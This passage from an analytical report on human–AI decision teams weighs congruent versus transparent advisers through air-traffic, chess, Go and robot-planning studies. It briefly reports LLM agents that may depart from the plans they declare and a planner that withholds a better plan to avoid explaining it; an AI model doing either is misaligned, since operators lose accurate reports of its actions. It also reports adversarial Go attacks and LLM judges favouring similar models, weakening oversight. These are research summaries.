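| Sweden, 134 degrees | Personal and group | Personal and group |

(Not every difference in likeness was significant when the researchers compared the models pair by pair.)

Controllers did not consistently prefer personalised advice, and in the first Italian conflict they preferred the machine's own solution. *Modern ATM via Human/Automation Learning Optimisation*, the European Commission's summary of the project on CORDIS, says that personalisation mattered "but not in a uniform direction".

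The last column of the table suggests a reason. Wherever the ratings differed, controllers agreed more with the advice that seemed more like their own, whichever model had produced it. In the first Italian conflict, the personal model's advice seemed less like their own work than the optimal advice did. The researchers had built each personal model from only six solutions, and most controllers' solutions varied. The Italian result therefore looks more like a failure to build a congruent system than evidence against having one.

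These ratings have a weakness, though, because each controller judged agreement and likeness at the same moment. A controller who liked the advice may simply have assumed that they would have done the same. The four controllers in the MUFASA follow-up may have made a similar assumption when they thought the advice came from a colleague.

A comparison based on earlier behaviour avoids this problem. The researchers knew how much separation each controller had left between aircraft when working by hand. They split the controllers in each country into two halves by how close their usual separation was to the optimal model's target. For the second Italian conflict with the fullest explanation, the typical controller in the closer half kept exactly the advised separation, while the typical controller in the other half changed it by 2.57 nautical miles.

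The researchers chose this division after noticing a pattern in the data. Seven measures, three levels of explanation and four conflicts gave 84 possible tests, of which about four would be significant by chance. Eleven were significant, and in ten of those the closer half responded more favourably. The measures are related to one another, so this count is only a rough guide, but it supports the idea that controllers respond better to advice that fits their habits.

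Transparency had no significant overall effect, though controllers tended to be less receptive when explanations were fuller. In the second Italian conflict, agreement with the group model's advice rose with fuller explanation, but agreement with the personal and optimal advice fell. Westin and colleagues think this happened because knowing the target separation helped controllers notice when it differed from the one they preferred.

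A fall in acceptance can be a good result. CORDIS gives the hypothetical example of a system whose advice is poor, where a clear explanation should make operators less willing to follow it. But nobody showed that the advice the MAHALO controllers changed was poor. The optimal model always aimed for more than the required 5 nautical miles of separation, and controllers often changed its advice because they preferred a different margin. The experiment therefore did not test whether controllers relied on the advice correctly. None of its seven measures covered trust either, although the project's research question mentioned it.

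The explanations were also limited, mainly giving controllers the system's target separation. The researchers left it to future systems to explain why a solution was better than the controller's own. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about the traceability half of the tenet.

Based on the project, Cocchioni and colleagues advise designers to personalise the separation distance and to collect much more data from each controller. They want the system to look for the best solution rather than merely mimic people. It should adjust that solution to the operator's preferences where appropriate, and explain itself when it goes against them. This seems sensible, since that is when an operator is most likely to need an explanation. Some of their other recommendations go further than the results support. For example, they see no added benefit in advice based on the group's preferences, yet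 the Swedish controllers clearly preferred it to the optimal advice in one of their two conflicts.

They also conclude that "as long as the system is doing the right thing, transparency is not required". This comes close to the short wording of the tenet, that congruence can replace traceability. But the experiment supports this conclusion only for acceptance, in a task where the controller could judge the advice by looking at the traffic. An operator who cannot tell whether the system is doing the right thing needs some way to find out.

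Personalised advice can also push an operator towards one way of working. CORDIS gives the example of controllers who prefer to turn both aircraft slightly. MAHALO always advised turning only one, so even a personal model could not suggest the solution these controllers would have chosen. Controllers also had to compare the advice with their own plan, which added to their work.

### Whether people want a machine like themselves

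MUFASA and MAHALO both used an operator's recorded behaviour as a guide to what that operator would want from a machine. *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* (Basu, Yang and colleagues, 2018) gives a reason to doubt this. It tested the assumption that drivers want a car that is as aggressive or defensive as they are. People tended to prefer a car that drove significantly more defensively than they did. They also tended to choose the style they believed was their own, although they actually drove more aggressively.

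A car trained on someone's driving would therefore drive as they do and still disappoint them as a passenger. Asking people how they drive would have been a better guide to what they wanted, even though their answers were less accurate. People may also have a good reason to want a car to drive differently than they do, since a driver who brakes late knows when they are going to brake and a passenger does not.

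### Advisers that make human mistakes

An experiment has to include bad advice to test whether people rely on advice correctly. Grgić-Hlača, Castelluccia and Gummadi (2022), in *Taking Advice from (Dis)Similar Machines*, included it in online experiments with 901 people. The tasks were to judge whether a person in a photograph was over 21, whether a defendant would reoffend, and whether someone on a speed date wanted to see their date again.

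The researchers first measured how often people got each case right. They then made three kinds of adviser by changing some of the correct answers to wrong ones. Human-like advisers were wrong on the cases people found hardest, anti-human-like advisers were wrong on the cases people found easiest, and the third kind made errors at random. In each comparison, all three kinds were equally accurate, either matching the majority vote of people (76% for the photographs) or scoring 84%.

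Participants answered each case, saw the advice and answered again. For the first 25 cases, they were then told whether they and the adviser had been right, so they could learn where the adviser went wrong. For the next 25, they received no such feedback, but earned money for correct answers and lost money for wrong ones.

Participants saw the advisers with more human-like errors as more useful, accurate and predictable, even though they were no more accurate. They were also more likely to change their answer when such an adviser disagreed with them. But an adviser that makes human mistakes seldom disagrees with people. The anti-human-like advisers disagreed far more often, so they influenced more decisions overall, and they improved people's accuracy slightly more.

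Suppose one person gets 76 of 100 cases right. The best possible result comes from taking all of the good advice and none of the bad, and the worst comes from doing the reverse.

| Adviser | Adviser's own score | Person's best possible score | Person's worst possible score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes exactly the same errors as the person | 76 | 76 | 76 |
| Errs only where the person is right | 76 | 100 | 52 |
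| More accurate, and errs only where the person also errs | 84 | 84 | 76 |
| More accurate, but errs only where the person is right | 84 | 100 | 60 |

The adviser in the first row can neither harm nor help. The adviser in the second row could correct every mistake if the person could tell its good advice from its bad. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues found that people fell further short of the best possible score with advisers like the second, because they were less willing to take opposing advice from them.

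An earlier experiment suggests how that reluctance arises. In 2006, Poornima Madhavan, Douglas Wiegmann and Frank Lacson gave people an automated aid for spotting targets. When the aid missed targets that people found easy, they trusted it less and disagreed with it more on the difficult ones, where they most needed help, so their overall performance suffered. This supports congruence better than the results on acceptance alone, because an unfamiliar pattern of errors led people to reject useful advice.

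Like the MUFASA replays, the advisers that Grgić-Hlača and colleagues built did no reasoning, so the results show how people respond to human-like errors, not human-like reasoning. The participants made quick predictions rather than doing skilled work, and the advisers could give only one of two answers. A current language model can produce a long argument for its answer, which may change how readily people accept it.

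The adviser in the third row of the table best suits an operator who has trouble telling good advice from bad. It is right wherever the operator is right, so its advice can help but never mislead. A designer could not build it just by copying the operator, because it must also do better on the cases the operator finds hard.

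## Judging whether congruence is achievable and what it costs

A system that outperforms its operator must differ from the operator in some way. If the strongest systems differ in how they reason, a designer who insists on congruence will have to give up some performance, and on some problems may not achieve congruence no matter how much they give up.

### Why strong systems might reason unlike people

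The usual example comes from the board game Go. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program by the AI company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one. Its 37th move in the second game surprised both Lee and the commentators. AlphaGo had learned from the games of strong human players before it improved by playing against itself, and it put the chance of a person choosing that move at about one in 10,000. So it had a model of human play and departed from it. (In the fourth game Lee played a move that AlphaGo had rated about as unlikely. The program answered badly and lost.)

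Developers reward a game-playing program for winning, and nothing in the reward favours human methods. Many of those methods help people cope with limits that a machine doesn't have. A chess player considers a handful of moves because nobody can keep thousands in mind. A program that can examine thousands may win more games by doing so.

This shows that nothing pushes the system towards human reasoning, but not that anything pushes it away. The game itself might lead people and machines to the same ideas. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) reports evidence of this in AlphaGo's successor. AlphaZero learned chess without seeing any human games, yet many human chess concepts corresponded strongly to patterns that emerged inside its network during training.

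The similarity is only in representations, since AlphaZero examines tens of thousands of positions per second when choosing a move, which no person does. A designer would probably need little effort to get a system that shares many of an expert's concepts, but more to get one that also uses them as the expert does.

### Teaching the machine's concepts to grandmasters

Congruence is a relation between two parties, so it can also increase if the person changes. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried this with chess in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*. They looked for concepts that AlphaZero used and people apparently didn't, then taught them to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

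AlphaZero combines a network, which evaluates positions and suggests moves, with a search through possible continuations. For a given position, the researchers took the continuation AlphaZero preferred and one it rejected. They recorded the network's internal values z at each step t of both, and looked for a list of weights v that satisfied

minimise |v₁| + |v₂| + … such that v · z⁺(t) ≥ v · z⁻(t) at every step t

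where z⁺ belongs to the preferred continuation and z⁻ to the rejected one. The weights pick out something that is more present all along the line AlphaZero chose. Minimising their total size keeps most of them at zero, so that v captures one idea rather than a mixture. For plans that prevent something, the researchers reversed the inequality.

This produced far too many candidates, so Schut and colleagues filtered them with two tests. The first was whether a concept could be taught to another program. They took an early version of AlphaZero that seldom chose the finished version's move in positions illustrating the concept, trained it on some of those positions and tested it on the rest. This eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. The second test was whether v was easier to reconstruct from patterns in AlphaZero's games than from patterns in grandmasters' games, and it eliminated 27.1% of the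 remaining candidates.

The second test measures only loosely what people know. The researchers ran both sets of games through AlphaZero's network, so the comparison shows which patterns arise in people's games. A grandmaster may understand an idea but rarely reach a position that calls for it. AlphaZero's games also produced only about 3% and 5% more independent patterns than the grandmasters' games in the two layers the researchers searched.

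Each grandmaster first solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions to those puzzles, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody named or explained the concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
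| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small. If each concept counts as one data point, whole-number gains and losses in that pattern give a standard error of at least 0.3. Even with an error of 0.3, the gain would probably be more than luck.

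What the grandmasters learned is less certain. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that they may have just got used to looking for strange moves rather than learned what they were taught, although they think top players are less prone to this. When the researchers taught the early version of AlphaZero, they also trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games, which could separate the two explanations. They had no such comparison for the grandmasters.

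One of the puzzles shows how AlphaZero's play differs from a grandmaster's. The grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further up the board, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then brought the bishop back to the same square. Four moves after the detour began, White could give up its queen for a bishop and a knight. This sacrifice leaves White better if Black's pawn has advanced, but lost if it hasn't. The first move looks pointless on its own, but a strong player who sees the whole line can understand the reason for it.

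Schut and colleagues suspect that people approach a chess position with fixed expectations about which concepts apply, while AlphaZero puts less weight on material and switches more readily from one side of the board to the other. In Minsky's terms, people and AlphaZero share much of their knowledge but use different frames to decide what is relevant.

Teaching the person can therefore close part of the gap, but this was a favourable case. The pupils were among the best players in the world, and chess has a common notation and centuries of shared theory. They still disagreed with AlphaZero on more than half of the new puzzles, and they had learned to find some of AlphaZero's moves but not to search as it does. An air force would have to extract the concepts from each new system before teaching them to its operators, and might have to retrain those operators whenever the developer updated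 the system. Teaching therefore fits better as part of the fourth tenet, on joint training, than as a replacement for the first.

### Failures that people do not share

Strong systems can also do worse than people in unexpected situations. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to play against KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. The program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at settings well above human level by leading it into serious blunders, yet human amateurs could beat the program. A 2024 follow-up tested several defences against such attacks. Some stopped the known attack, but newly trained opponents defeated all of them.

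This partly supports the worry that a method no human would use may be faulty or unvalidated. KataGo's results against ordinary opponents did not reveal the weakness, and a military system will face opponents who are looking for one. But a system that reasoned like an experienced officer would presumably fall for some of the tricks that work on experienced officers. Its advantage would be that commanders already know many of those tricks and train against them.

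KataGo's blunders also weaken the case for judging a system on average performance alone. But we can't conclude that congruence would have prevented them, because nobody has built an equally strong Go program that reasons like a person and tested it in the same way.

### Norvig, LeCun and the taxi driver

Zacharias and colleagues record two objections to their own tenet, both aimed at its second half. The first, from Peter Norvig, a computer scientist and long-time research director at Google, is that designing for transparency can lead to worse results. The book cites his example of language modelling, where probabilistic models trained on data succeeded. Large language models have since made the example much stronger, because nobody has written a set of grammar rules that performs nearly as well.

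Norvig's objection is strongest when a designer makes a system transparent by restricting it to a method people can follow. A designer would build congruence by hand the same way, so the objection applies to both congruence and transparency. It is weaker when the designer leaves the method alone and adds a record of what it did, because the record takes storage and computing time but need not change the answer.

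Making a system more like people does not always reduce its performance. Muttenthaler and colleagues' vision networks improved at most ordinary tasks when they were made more humanlike, but in chess the networks that best predict people's moves are not the ones that play best. This is probably because human categories are a good guide to which objects belong together, while human moves include mistakes. A designer can therefore expect to lose more performance by copying human decisions than by copying human categories, at least where people are not very good at the decisions.

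The second objection came from Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, who asked, "How important is the interpretability of your taxi driver?" People get into taxis without examining how the driver thinks. They rely on the licence, the driver's record and the driver's own wish not to crash. Since people are unreliable about their own reasons, examining the driver's thinking might not reveal much.

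But the taxi driver is a poor example of a system without congruence. Driver and passenger share a frame for the journey, and the passenger can ask why they have left the motorway. The book's answer, in a footnote, is that the driver's reasoning does not matter until he takes you to the wrong local airport when you are late for a flight. That case supports traceability more than congruence, because a passenger who could see the destination on a screen would notice the mistake in time, even without knowing how the driver chooses between roads.

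The book's main reply is that being able to understand and correct a decision often matters more than getting the best result. This is true when the system's goals or data may be wrong in ways the operator can recognise. It is less convincing when the system is better at the task than the operator, whose corrections may then make the results worse. The book does not explain how to tell these situations apart or decide how much performance to give up.

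### What is lost when errors overlap

Even if a congruent system were just as accurate as an incongruent one, congruence would have another drawback, because a system that makes the same mistakes as its user can't correct them.

A back-up slide in Zacharias's 2016 presentation gives the example of a human who is right 90% of the time and a machine that is right 85% of the time. If they fail independently, both are wrong in 0.10 × 0.15 = 1.5% of cases, so at least one is right in 98.5% (the slide rounds this to 98%). If their errors overlap as much as in the earlier example of error consistency (κ of about 0.45), both are wrong in 6.5% of cases. The chance that at least one is right then falls to 93.5%, even though their individual accuracies haven't changed.

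| | Independent errors | Overlapping errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 76.5% | 81.5% |
| Only the human right | 13.5% | 8.5% |
| Only the machine right | 8.5% | 3.5% |
| Both wrong | 1.5% | 6.5% |

The 98.5% and 93.5% are maximums, which the team reaches only if it picks the right answer every time the two disagree. If there are only two possible answers and the team settles each disagreement by tossing a coin, it scores 87.5% in both columns, below the 90% the human scores alone. To beat the human, it has to settle more than 61% of the disagreements correctly in the first column and 71% in the second.

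Overlapping errors also make agreement weaker evidence that a judgment is right. Compared with independent errors, they raise the rate at which the operator and the machine agree from 78% to 88% of cases, and the share of those agreements that are wrong from about 2% to more than 7%. An operator who treats agreement as confirmation would therefore be wrong almost four times as often when the two agree, and would have fewer disagreements to prompt a second look.

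The same slide also shows a second arrangement, in which human and machine work in series and both have to be right. If their errors are independent, the team succeeds in 76.5% of cases. Zacharias does not calculate the success rate when errors overlap, but the table gives 81.5%, so similarity helps here. For example, if a pilot and an autonomous wingman must both identify an aircraft as hostile before either fires, they will complete more justified attacks if they tend to be right on the same occasions. They will also be more likely to agree to attack the wrong aircraft.

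### How teams of people and machines perform

Real teams often fall far short of the ceiling. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together. The table gives average differences as Hedges' g, which measures a difference relative to the spread of the scores. A value of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

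| Comparison | Average difference (g) |
|---|---|
| Team against people alone | +0.64 |
| Team against the better of the two | −0.23 |
| The same, for decisions | −0.27 |
| The same, for creating content | +0.19 (not significant) |
| The same, where people were better than the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI was better than people | −0.54 |

On average, people did better with the AI than alone, but the team did worse than the better of the two working alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to follow the AI. They illustrate this with two tasks from another study, which used the same design for both. In classifying birds, people alone scored 81%, the AI alone 73% and the team 90%. In detecting fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 55%, the AI alone 73% and the team 69%.

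If errors were independent, the maximum team accuracy on these two tasks would be about 95% and 88%. The bird team got most of the way to its maximum, while the review team was less accurate than the machine alone. So errors that differ from the operator's mainly help an operator who can recognise them, which fits what Grgić-Hlača and colleagues found with advisers whose errors were unlike people's.

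The meta-analysis doesn't settle whether congruent systems make better partners, because it didn't compare systems by how closely their reasoning or errors resembled people's. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of the task to the person and the AI in advance. The AI systems studied are also several years old. Current ones outperform people on many more tasks, so these results suggest that a person's involvement is now less likely to improve a decision.

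It may be possible to improve the operator's judgement without changing the machine. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the same studies and found that participants mostly hadn't been able to learn when to rely on the AI. The typical experiment lasted one session, with about 30 cases and no practice, and only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions in which people found out whether each decision had been correct.

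When people received both this feedback and the AI's explanations, the team's average result was 0.30 above the better of the person or the AI working alone. With explanations but no feedback, it was 0.31 below. The positive figure comes from 24 of the 370 results, and its margin of error includes zero. No experiment had varied the feedback, so the conditions may have differed in other ways, as Berger and colleagues acknowledge. Still, the pattern makes sense, because operators can't learn from explanations when a system is reliable unless they sometimes find out how its decisions turned out. In combat they may learn this late or never, so they would need to gain this experience in exercises and simulation.

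Research on AI systems that supervise other AI systems gives more direct evidence of the drawbacks of similarity. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Shashwat Goel and colleagues (2025) measured how similar language models' mistakes were, taking into account which wrong answers they gave. Models acting as judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. A stronger model learning from a weaker one's answers improved more if the two had been less alike. Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes were becoming more similar as the models improved.

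*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar problem. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. These findings concern pairs of machines. Similarity may do less harm when the supervisor is a person, who has other sources of information, such as a view out of the window.

### When to insist on congruence

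Whether to require congruence depends first on how good the human method is. If proficient people already solve the problem well, as experienced controllers do with ordinary crossings of two aircraft, a designer can copy their approach and lose little performance. If an air force is buying the system because people are too slow or make too many mistakes, copying them would defeat the purpose. The customer can measure the loss by asking for two versions, one congruent and one free to use any method, and running both on the same cases, including some an opponent has designed.

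The second consideration is what other checks the operator has. Some solutions can be checked no matter how strangely the system reached them. A program can verify that a planned route keeps aircraft apart or that a formal mathematical proof is valid, and congruence adds little safety in such cases. Congruence matters more when the operator has to judge a recommendation in seconds, rarely learns how earlier ones turned out, and would reject good advice because it looked odd. It also matters more when human and machine have to act on the same reading of a situation, as the pilot and the wingman do.

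If the operator's job is to catch the system's mistakes, a customer who requires the system to share the operator's reasoning should also require an independent check that doesn't share it. The check could be a different program, a second person with different training, or a fixed rule about minimum fuel.

A customer can also require congruence for only part of the system. Mission-planning software could use the same categories as experienced human planners for threats, targets and acceptable risk, then search far more routes than they could. The planners could check whether the software had represented the mission correctly. To judge the route it chose, they would still need to see why it had rejected the one they expected.

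## Choosing between the expected plan and an explained one

When planners expect one route and the software picks another, a designer has two remedies. The software can switch to the expected route, or it can give the planners the information they are missing so that its own route makes sense to them. Researchers in human-aware planning, many of them at Arizona State University, have put both remedies into one calculation that measures what a designer gives up for congruence (the first remedy) and for transparency (the second).

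The calculation needs two models of the task. The system's model contains the starting situation, the goal, and the available actions with their requirements, effects and costs. The observer's model is what the person believes about these things. A plan that is optimal in the system's model may look wasteful or impossible to the observer.

### Doing what the observer expects

An explicable plan is one close to the plan the observer expects. In *Plan Explicability and Predictability for Robot Task Planning*, Zhang, Sreedharan and colleagues (2015) had a planner minimise the cost of its plan plus a penalty for distance from the expected one. They had no direct access to the expected plan, so they estimated this distance by having people watch a robot and label each action with the task it seemed to serve. An action that seemed to serve no task, such as driving back to where the robot had just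 been, got no label. A statistical model learned to predict the labels, and a plan's explicability was the share of its actions that received one.

One experiment used a robot that built towers from blocks. Some blocks were heavy and took more effort to lift but looked the same as the light ones. The least-effort plan therefore sometimes moved several light blocks around a heavy one, which looked pointless. Thirteen people watched videos of explicable and least-effort plans for eight towers. They could assign a task to 97.3% of the actions in the explicable plans and 77.8% in the least-effort ones, and rated the plans' comprehensibility 9.65 and 6.92 out of 10, respectively. In a separate simulation, plans that accounted for expectations averaged about 6.5% more steps.

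An explicable plan, like strategic conformance, matches only the person's visible solution, not the reasoning behind it. The experiment didn't try a simpler remedy for the tower plans, which was to tell the observer which block was heavy.

### Correcting what the observer believes

Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, developed the remedy of correcting a person's model of the robot. Their example is Fetch, a robot that has to tuck in its arm and crouch before it moves, or it may topple over. To someone who doesn't know this, tucking the arm looks like a wasted step. The person's model of Fetch is wrong in three ways, but telling them that Fetch must tuck its arm before moving is enough to make the robot's plan look best.

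An explanation here is the smallest set of corrections that makes the plan look best to the observer. It has to show that the plan works and that it is better than the alternatives. Several sets may be equally small, and *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) cites evidence that people value them differently even when they are formally equivalent.

### The trade-off in symbols and in an example

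Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2017), in *Balancing Explicability and Explanations*, combined the two remedies. Write C(π, M) for the cost of plan π in model M, and C*(M) for the cost of the cheapest plan in that model. S is the system's model, O is the observer's, and O + E is the observer's model after a set of corrections E. The planner chooses π and E together to

minimise |E| + α × [C(π, S) − C*(S)]

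such that π works in S, and C(π, O + E) = C*(O + E)

The planner minimises the number of facts it must convey plus α times the extra cost of its plan. It considers only plans that will work and that the observer, once told those facts, will think best. A large α favours explaining because extra cost then counts heavily. If α is zero, the planner picks whichever plan needs the fewest facts.

Suppose a truck has to cross a river. The bridge is closed, the road around costs 14, and the ford costs 10 because the river is low. The observer is right about the road but thinks the bridge is open and would cost 6, and that the ford would cost 18.

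| Facts conveyed | Bridge, as the observer sees it | Road | Ford | Looks best | Extra cost in reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 14 | 18 | Bridge | Impossible |
| River low | 6 | 14 | 10 | Bridge | Impossible |
| Bridge closed | Closed | 14 | 18 | Road | 4 |
| Both | Closed | 14 | 10 | Ford | 0 |

If conveying a fact costs p, in the same units as the routes, the road costs p + 4 in total and the ford 2p. The ford is better when 2p is less than p + 4, so when p is below 4. If each fact costs 1, the totals are 5 for the road and 2 for the ford, so the system should explain and take the ford. If each fact costs 6, perhaps because the radio link is poor, the totals are 10 and 12, and the truck should take the road. (In the formula, α is 1/p, so the switch comes at α = 0.25.)

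Every row includes an explanation, because the route the observer expects the truck to take does not exist. This is a problem for the tenet's "and/or" wording, under which a congruent system needs no transparency. Even a planner whose only goal is to meet expectations has to convey a fact when it cannot meet them.

Taking the road also leaves the observer with a false belief about the plan, even though everything the system said was true. The observer accepts the road as the best route because nobody has mentioned the river, and will be wrong about the ford again tomorrow. The 2017 paper on model reconciliation defines a stricter kind of explanation, a "monotonic" one, that no further true fact can overturn. The road can't have one, because it isn't the best route. A commander might reasonably require the system to disclose whenever it has passed over a better plan to avoid explaining it.

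### How people responded

A second paper, *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2018), tested whether people explain plans in this way. Participants played a robot in a damaged building and corrected a teammate's outdated map to justify 12 routes. Twelve participants were asked only to show that each route was correct and optimal, and they mostly marked every difference between the maps. Another ten were also asked to be brief, and they mostly found the smallest set of differences sufficient to justify the route. Many people in the first group added written comments, and participants were less sure that map corrections were sufficient than that they were necessary.

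A further 27 people played the commander. They saw a route on their own map, could pay 5 points for an explanation, and won 50 points for judging correctly whether the route was the best one or lost 20 for judging wrongly. Most of those who asked for an explanation then judged correctly. The routes came in three kinds:

| Route | Average facts needed | Average cost to the robot |
|---|---|---|
| The robot's best | 2.5 | 5.5 |
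| A compromise | 1 | 8.5 |
| The one the person expected | None | 16 |

On these averages, explaining fully has the lowest total if conveying each fact adds less than 2 units, the compromise has the lowest total between 2 and 7.5, and the expected route has the lowest total above 7.5. The averages come from different sets of maps, so the thresholds are only illustrative.

People asked for explanations considerably less often when the route was the one their map implied, but still asked about a third of the time. Chakraborti and colleagues attribute this partly to the game's 400-point penalty for approving an impossible route, and partly to the effort of working out the best route. One group of people also asked much more readily than the other, so a single α would not suit everyone. The published counts for this comparison add up to 447 routes, although 27 people with 12 maps each would have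 seen only 324, so the exact rates may be unreliable.

Most participants strongly agreed that their trust in the robot had grown during the game. But the study had no comparison group, and every route the robot proposed would have worked, so the result can't show whether people would have lost trust in a less reliable robot.

### When the observer does not know the goal

The truck's observer knew its destination, but someone who meets a robot in a corridor often has to infer its goal from its movement. Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, separated two inferences that earlier work had tended to treat as one. Predictable motion is what an observer would expect given the goal, while legible motion lets an observer work out the goal quickly and confidently.

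Their model assumes that observers expect efficient movement. In simplified form, if all goals were equally likely at the start,

P(goal, given the movement so far) ∝ e^(−wasted effort)

where wasted effort is how much the movement so far has added to the cheapest trip to that goal. Suppose a truck may be heading for a village or a depot. If its first turn adds nothing to the trip to the village and 2 units to the trip to the depot, the probability that it is going to the village is about 88%. A wider turn might add 1 unit to the village trip and 4 to the depot trip. The probability rises to 95%, although the turn is now less efficient and so less expected.

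Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, report a test in which 432 people recruited online watched a dot, a two-armed robot or a person reach for one of two objects close together. An exaggerated reach scored 6.75 for quick and correct guesses, and a direct one scored 5.73. The direct reach matched expectations better by 0.8 points on a seven-point scale. Both effects were small, and with the two-armed robot, the direct reach was no more expected than the exaggerated one. Five other people, asked how they thought that robot would move, gave five different answers, one of which was that it would move a single joint at a time. In a follow-up with 90 people, extreme exaggeration lowered confidence and made people more inclined to think the robot was reaching for neither object.

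The planning researchers use these words slightly differently. What Dragan and colleagues call predictable is close to what Zhang and colleagues call explicable. Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues (2018), in *Explicability?*, tried to settle the terms:

| Behaviour | What the observer already knows | What makes the behaviour qualify |
|---|---|---|
| Explicable | The goal | The plan is close to the expected one |
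| Predictable | The goal and the first steps | Few likely ways of finishing remain |
| Legible | The first steps, but not the goal | Few likely goals remain |

An explicable plan can be unpredictable, for example when two routes are equally good and the observer can't tell which one the truck will take. The terminology is still unsettled. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses "legibility" to mean the capacity to present an AI agent's decision-making in terms people can follow, which is closer to transparency.

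### What the calculation assumes, and what language models change

The reconciliation method assumes that the designer knows the observer's model. Suppose the system wrongly assumes that the observer already knows the river is low. It will explain only that the bridge is closed, and send the truck to the ford. The observer still thinks the ford costs 18 and the road 14, so the plan looks like a mistake. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) calls the assumption unrealistic in assistive robotics, because it is cumbersome for people to supply everything they believe. Its method uses a language model to predict, from the person's question and the robot's own data, where the person's model differs from the robot's.

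Using a language model in place of the observer makes the method easier to use, but the model's prediction can be wrong. Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024), in *Theory of Mind abilities of Large Language Models in Human-Robot Interaction*, asked language models to judge how a person would see a robot's behaviour. The models did well on plain descriptions, but irrelevant changes to the description could disrupt their answers. Those models are now old, so a designer would need to repeat the test on a current one before relying on it.

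The calculation also assumes that the observer reasons as well as the planner. Anyone can compare three routes, but few people could find the best of several thousand, even with every fact corrected. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) points out that no algorithm can always find the best plan either for systems that mix continuous and discrete change, and questions whether a plan has to be optimal to be explainable. A more realistic aim would be to show that a plan beats the two or three alternatives the observer has in mind.

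Explaining also takes time. In Chakraborti and colleagues' tests of the balancing method, when the two models differed in ten respects, the search took between 53 seconds and 93 minutes, depending on the problem. An air traffic controller with 15 seconds to respond could not use such an explanation unless the system had prepared it in advance. *Expectation-Aware Planning* (Sreedharan, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2019) presents a faster formulation that treats explaining as an action within the plan. The planner can then schedule an explanation like any other step, or use an ordinary step to convey the same information. For example, a robot can show the commander that a corridor is clear by driving through it in the commander's view.

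All of these methods treat the system's model as true and correct the observer's. If the truck's river gauge is broken, the system will explain a route through deep water as if it were safe. *Bi-Directional Mental Model Reconciliation for Human-Robot Interaction with Large Language Models* (2025) proposes a dialogue in which either side can correct the other. The dialogue can start when the person interrupts or when an action contradicts the robot's expectations. This suits the tenet better, since a commander may know something the sensors haven't detected.

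A language model's effect on the original calculation depends on which part of the work it does. In *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (2026), language models translate a user's questions into formal terms and the formal explanations back into ordinary language, while specialised algorithms do the planning. The explanation still comes from the planning model that produced the plan, although the translation can introduce errors. Other agents use a language model to plan, describe the plan and carry it out, without separating these tasks. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) examines whether such agents keep to the kind of plan they announce or fall back on reacting one step at a time. It proposes that the agent declare a planning mode and that fixed software then pass the task to a program built for that mode. Without such a control, an operator could approve a sensible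 plan that the agent never follows.

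## Designing a solution that can be traced

An operator can tell that an agent has abandoned its declared plan only if the agent leaves a trace of its decisions. A device that stores only position, speed and control movements is not enough, because it will show that an unmanned aircraft left its route but not why.

### What a decision record contains

Suppose an unmanned aircraft is carrying blood to a field hospital. At 14:07 it turns west, away from its planned route. To let someone follow this decision, the record would need entries like these (all invented):

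| Part of the record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Goal and limits | Deliver by 15:00, with at least a 95% chance of arriving safely and at least 2 kg of fuel left |
| Inputs | 6.5 kg of fuel on board; a 12:40 report of icing on the planned route |
| Assumptions | The ice has not moved since 12:40; the wind will not change |
| Options | Planned route, western detour, eastern detour |
| Reason for the choice | Only the western detour meets every limit |
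| Confidence | 97% chance of safe arrival, with no allowance for the age of the icing report |
| Versions | Route planner 4.2, icing model 1.7, terrain map of 3 March |

The entry for options would include the planner's estimates for each one:

| Option | Distance | Arrival | Fuel left | Chance of safe arrival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planned route | 60 km | 14:37 | 3.5 kg | 80% |
| Western detour | 84 km | 14:49 | 2.3 kg | 97% |
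| Eastern detour | 100 km | 14:57 | 1.5 kg | 98% |

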